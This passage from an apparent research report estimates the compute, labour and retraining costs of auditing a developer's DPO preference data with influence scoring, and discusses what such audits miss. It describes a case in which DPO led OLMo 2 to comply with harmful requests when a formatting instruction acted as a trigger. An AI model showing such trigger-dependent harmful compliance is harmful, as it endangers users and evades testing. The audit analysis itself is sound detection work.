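The first two rates come from runs on 378,000 and 100,000 real preference pairs. Liu and colleagues instead used Wikipedia text and processed 83.9 sequences a second on four H200 GPUs. A preference pair needs two sequences, one for each response, so their rate is equivalent to 0.095 GPU-seconds per pair.

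The number of checkpoints explains part of the spread. If Goodfire used four, as the original LESS does, each pass took about 0.3 seconds per pair, close to Min and colleagues' rate. Hardware is harder to compare. Min and colleagues trained their reward model on an RTX A6000, a workstation card much slower than an H100, and may have used the same card for the timings.

The compute required also depends on text length. Liu and colleagues' sequences were all 512 tokens long, so their GPUs spent no time on padding. Real conversations vary in length and can be far longer. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) trained on Dolci with a limit of 4,096 tokens for each prompt and response. If sequences averaged 1,500 tokens, the 80 GPU-hours would become about 235.

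The choice of software alone can change the compute time threefold. On the same GPUs, model and text, an older library called LogIX processed 24.2 sequences a second, a rate at which the full dataset would take about 275 GPU-hours.

Liu and colleagues timed only 512 sequences, which took six seconds, so the 80 GPU-hour estimate is extrapolated from a very short run. Extrapolating from a short run can also make a method look slower than it is. Bergson's full-size EK-FAC took about 17 minutes for the same 512 sequences, which would extrapolate to 13,000 GPU-hours, but much of that time probably went into decomposing the large covariance matrices, which takes no longer for 3 million pairs than for a thousand.

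Counting operations gives an independent check on the measured GPU time. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass takes another 2 to carry gradients through the layers, and 2 more if it also computes gradients for the full weight matrices. With 7.6 billion parameters and 1,024 tokens per pair, the total of 4 to 6 comes to 3.1 to 4.7 × 10¹³ operations per pair. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 3 million pairs would take 65 to 98 GPU-hours. The fastest measured rate is already in this range, so better software can't reduce the GPU time much further.

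DPO adds a smaller amount of compute. Each pair's weight σ(−m) depends on the reference model's log-probabilities, which take about 33 GPU-hours of forward passes to compute unless the developer saved them during training.

For a 72-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues measured 7.2 sequences a second on four H200s. At that rate, 3 million pairs would take about 930 GPU-hours, and the estimate from the operation count is almost the same. Scaling up Goodfire's rate tenfold gives about 10,000 GPU-hours, a more conservative estimate for long conversations and several checkpoints.

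### Prices and extra queries

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the hourly price of an H100 at $2.95 and that of an H200 at $6.88 on 28 November 2026. The H200 price had risen 14.7% in a week. Estimates also depend on whether they use advertised prices or the prices customers pay. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the median advertised price for an H100 in mid-October was $3.53, well above what customers were paying.

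| Model size | Basis of estimate | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Liu and colleagues' rate, H200 | 80 | $550 |
| 7 billion | Goodfire's rate, H100 | 1,020 | $3,000 |
| 72 billion | Liu and colleagues' rate, H200 | 930 | $6,400 |
| 72 billion | Ten times Goodfire's rate, H100 | 10,000 | $30,000 |

Using H100s with a moderate batch size might lower the cheapest estimate further, to about $240. An H100 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H200 but has less memory. Liu and colleagues used 88 GB per GPU only because they chose the largest batch that fitted. With a batch size of one, the 7-billion-parameter model needed 28.5 GB.

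Once the program has stored compressed gradients, scoring each additional behaviour takes little compute. Heo and colleagues extracted gradients for about 270,000 instruction examples once and reused them for seven selection targets. Each target then took about 0.07 GPU-hours, including the gradients of its own validation examples. If that time grew in proportion to the dataset, 3 million pairs would take at most 0.8 GPU-hours per target. Min and colleagues' scoring time, 92 seconds for 100,000 pairs, gives nearly the same figure. Scoring twenty behaviours would therefore take about 16 GPU-hours, which would cost under $50 on H100s.

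A judge model doesn't get cheaper per rating as the audit grows. At the price per pair in the OLMo 2 study, rating all 3 million pairs would cost about $4,000 for one behaviour and $80,000 for 20, unless the model rated all 20 behaviours in one reading of each pair.

### Choosing behaviours and building queries

The auditor first has to express each behaviour as a query. The cheapest way is to write examples by hand. Fifty pairs were enough for Min and colleagues' detector, so 20 behaviours would need about 1,000. Assuming each pair takes ten minutes and the writer costs $40 an hour, the total is about $6,700. The labour costs that follow are also assumptions. Handwritten examples may match the training data poorly, though, which would make the scores less accurate.

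Goodfire took a more careful approach to finding examples. It kept a prompt only if the model gave some harmful responses after DPO with the added formatting instruction, but none before DPO or without the instruction. This filter ensured that the query described the behaviour DPO had introduced rather than harmful compliance in general. A search as large as Goodfire's for each of 20 behaviours would cost about $42,000 in judging fees, though most behaviours are probably easier to elicit.

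Mahadik and colleagues give a reason to avoid using loss on a general validation set as the query, even though every developer already has such a set. They trained models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with many combinations of learning rate and β, and compared each final model's validation loss with its benchmark results. The pooled rank correlations were only 0.10 to 0.18. At the smallest size, the settings with the lowest loss produced the worst chat performance. They varied the training settings, not the data, but an influence score for a loss so weakly related to behaviour is unlikely to explain that behaviour.

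### Reading the top pairs

The 500 highest-scoring pairs for each of 20 behaviours come to 10,000 pairs. Reading them at three minutes each takes 500 hours and costs $20,000. Reading all 3 million pairs would take 150,000 hours and cost $6 million, so even a rather inaccurate ranking is valuable.

Simpler filters don't shorten the list enough. Djuhera and colleagues scored the responses in five open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, the scores matched only 70% to 80% of the labels. At a similar rate, this filter would flag 600,000 to 900,000 pairs in the developer's dataset, some of them because of the reward model's own mistakes.

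Auditors can also read far fewer pairs than they remove. Removing 8% of the data, as in the OLMo 2 study, would take out about 240,000 of the 3 million pairs. That is too many to read, but auditors could read a random sample of 400 of them in 20 hours and estimate the share of bad pairs to within about five percentage points.

### Retraining

Mahadik and colleagues report that their DPO experiments took 1,578 H100-hours for Qwen3-8B on Dolci, with 15 combinations of settings, and 771 for Llama-3.1-8B, with nine. If these totals cover only those runs, one run took about 105 H100-hours for Qwen and 86 for Llama. A run on 3 million pairs would take roughly 1,000 to 1,200 hours and cost $2,900 to $3,600. Retraining once therefore costs about as much as the most expensive scoring estimate for a model of this size, and takes over 12 times as much GPU time as the cheapest.

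Suppose the auditor finds five groups of pairs that seem to cause unwanted behaviours. Retraining without each group in turn, using two random seeds, takes ten runs. Two more runs with randomly chosen pairs removed provide a baseline. The 12 runs would take 12,000 to 15,000 H100-hours, more than the 11,849 that Mahadik and colleagues used for their entire study. Evaluating the finished models adds little, since that study's evaluations of Qwen3-8B took about three GPU-hours per checkpoint.

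Two seeds per group are enough to detect only large effects. With 12 runs for each of the five groups and for the baseline, as in Paulo and colleagues' experiment, the developer would pay about $210,000 to $260,000.

| Stage, for a model with about 8 billion parameters | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building queries | 1,000 handwritten pairs, or 20 large searches | $7,000–42,000 |
| Scoring | 3 million pairs, then 20 queries | $600–3,000 |
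| Reading | 10,000 pairs | $20,000 |
| Confirming causes | 12 retraining runs | $35,000–43,000 |
| Measuring the LDS, if wanted | 400 retraining runs | $1.2–1.4 million |

Without the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the audit costs about $60,000 to $110,000. Retraining is the largest item, and scoring accounts for less than 5% of the total. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the 12 retraining runs alone would cost about $320,000 to $390,000, if cost is proportional to parameter count.

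Measuring the LDS on the full dataset is hard to justify. The table assumes 400 runs, the number Quirke and colleagues used in their comparison. A smaller experiment is affordable. Mahadik and colleagues also trained on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which took about 19 H100-hours per run for Qwen3-8B and 5.4 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. At those rates, 400 runs would cost $22,000 for the larger model or $6,400 for the smaller one. But the top of a ranking becomes less reliable as a dataset grows, so a good LDS on 60,000 pairs is closer to an upper limit on the LDS for 3 million pairs than to an estimate of it.

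The confirmation runs could also use a smaller model to save compute. With 1.7 billion parameters, a run on Dolci took about 31 H100-hours, less than a third of the time for 8 billion. But the smaller model may learn something different from the same pairs. In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, the best training settings for one model size often did poorly at the next. At 0.6 billion parameters, even the evaluation was unreliable. Two judge models ranked nine versions of the model in nearly unrelated orders, with a correlation of −0.27, compared with at least 0.90 for all the larger sizes.

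Stopping training runs early may be safer. Mahadik and colleagues found that checkpoints 20% to 30% of the way through training helped predict which settings would end up best. If the same holds for removing data, short runs could rule out most false leads before the developer pays for complete ones. Nobody has tested this for audits, and early checkpoints would miss any behaviour that appears late in training.

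### From cheap scoring to a full audit

The case for auditing an entire production dataset usually starts from the low cost of scoring. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Scoring 3 million pairs costs a few thousand dollars.
2. The auditor has the pairs, the model and whatever else the method needs.
3. The highest-scoring pairs are largely responsible for the behaviour in question.
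4. Reading and retraining are affordable.
5. The auditor can list the behaviours that matter.

A full audit is feasible if all five conditions hold. They nearly hold for a developer who audits its own DPO data for a short list of behaviours and only needs to find groups of pairs. At least one condition fails if the auditor is an outsider, needs to identify individual pairs, or is looking for unexpected behaviours.

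The premise about the cost of scoring is the strongest. Measured rates and operation counts agree for a model with 7 billion parameters, and scoring would still be cheaper than the 12 retraining runs even with a tenfold error. At 72 billion parameters, the cautious estimate is $30,000, which is more than "a few thousand" but about the price of a single retraining run.

An audit requires access to the data and the model, and outsiders can rarely do one because they don't have the preference pairs. Ai2 (2026) lists the pairs, checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations among the things Goodfire needed for its work on Dolci. The recipe makes it possible to repeat the training.

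An outsider who has the preference pairs but not the training settings could end up studying a noticeably different model. Among the settings Mahadik and colleagues tried for a 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst results were 295 Elo points apart, so judges would prefer the best model's answers to the worst's about 85% of the time. DPO improved the model by only 176 points at the best settings, and the worst settings left it below its starting point.

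Developers have the preference pairs and the training recipe but may not have saved enough of the training state. The final checkpoint is enough for EK-FAC, but AdamW-influence also needs the optimizer's running averages from each step. For 7 billion parameters at 32 bits, one step's averages take up 56 GB. With batches of 128, an epoch over 3 million pairs has about 23,400 steps, so saving the averages at every step would fill 1.3 petabytes. Developers must therefore either capture the gradients during training or repeat the run exactly, which costs another $2,900 to $3,600.

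Capturing gradients during training also slows it down. When Liu and colleagues scored each batch against a target while fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model, the time per step rose from 89 to 146 milliseconds. Some of the extra time went into dropping low-scoring examples, a step an audit doesn't need. Storage is a bigger obstacle. Their most accurate practical version for a 7-billion-parameter model keeps ten masks of 8,192 entries for each layer. For a model with 224 weight matrices, that is 18 million numbers per pair, or 110 terabytes for 3 million pairs at 16 bits. Smaller masks would take about 7 terabytes but were much less accurate.

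Projected EK-FAC, the method behind the $550 estimate, produces the cheapest scores, but they had the lowest correlation with retraining in Liu and colleagues' test on OLMo-3-7B. In a dataset of 3 million pairs, most of the 500 highest-scoring pairs could be false matches. Group-level results are more reassuring, since removing the pairs that LESS ranked highest did reduce the harmful behaviour in OLMo 2. An auditor can therefore reasonably say that a certain kind of pair causes a behaviour, but should be much more careful about blaming a particular pair or labeller.

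Some behaviours may also not come from any small set of preference pairs. Rosser and Lee's failed attempts to filter out bold text and balanced answers suggest that this is common in supervised training. In such cases, a developer would learn that the audit's finding was wrong only after paying to retrain the model.

A developer can afford the reading and retraining for a model of about 8 billion parameters. Mahadik and colleagues tried 9 to 18 hyperparameter combinations for each model they trained on Dolci, so 12 confirmation runs take about as much compute as one such search. At 72 billion parameters, the developer would probably confirm only the most serious findings.

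These cost estimates assume DPO. Llama 2's comparisons were used to train reward models, and in such a pipeline the influence scores only estimate effects on the reward model. Confirming an effect on the language model's behaviour would also require repeating the reinforcement learning, so the retraining estimate is a lower bound in that case.

**Listing the behaviours.** Twenty queries can find the causes of at most 20 behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues offer a way to think about how many they leave out. Let cᵢ(x, y) measure how strongly a response y to the prompt x shows concept i. If the concepts contribute independently to the reward, the best possible policy satisfies

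log π(y|x) = log π₀(y|x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + a term that depends only on x

Each concept that correlates with the labels adds a term to the sum, whether or not anyone intended to reward it. The formula is a simplification, because concepts in real data are rarely independent. Even so, an audit with 20 queries examines only 20 terms of a sum that may have thousands.

An auditor can choose a topic well and still miss a behaviour that depends on a trigger. One who tested OLMo 2 only on plain harmful requests would have seen no reason to build a query. Goodfire's researchers noticed the problem because many prompts in a public collection of conversations happened to end with the same kind of formatting instruction.

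The researchers also tried to find behaviours without a query. They computed the same activation differences as for the probe on random samples of conversation prompts and training pairs, compared every prompt with every pair, and grouped those with similar patterns. Some clusters concerned formatting or wordier greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO but complied with afterwards. The matching training pairs rewarded compliance in one of these clusters but refusal in the other, so in the second case the model had learned the opposite of what the pairs were meant to teach.

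Goodfire doesn't claim that clustering alone would have rediscovered the specific behaviour triggered by formatting instructions. Clustering is also hard to apply to every pair. At the rate of Goodfire's probe, the forward passes for 3 million pairs would take only about 95 H100-hours, but standard clustering methods would then compare each pair with every other, making 4.5 trillion comparisons. Clustering a random sample requires fewer comparisons but can miss rare behaviours. If a pattern occurs in 300 of the 3 million pairs, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it.

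Bhalla and colleagues used statistical tests to find the fan fiction about fish. These tests scale better because they test each concept separately. A developer could run such tests first and use the results to choose some of the 20 queries. But the tests can only find concepts that the sparse autoencoder represents as features, and a pattern that appears in only a few hundred pairs may not stand out from chance when the developer tests thousands of features at once.
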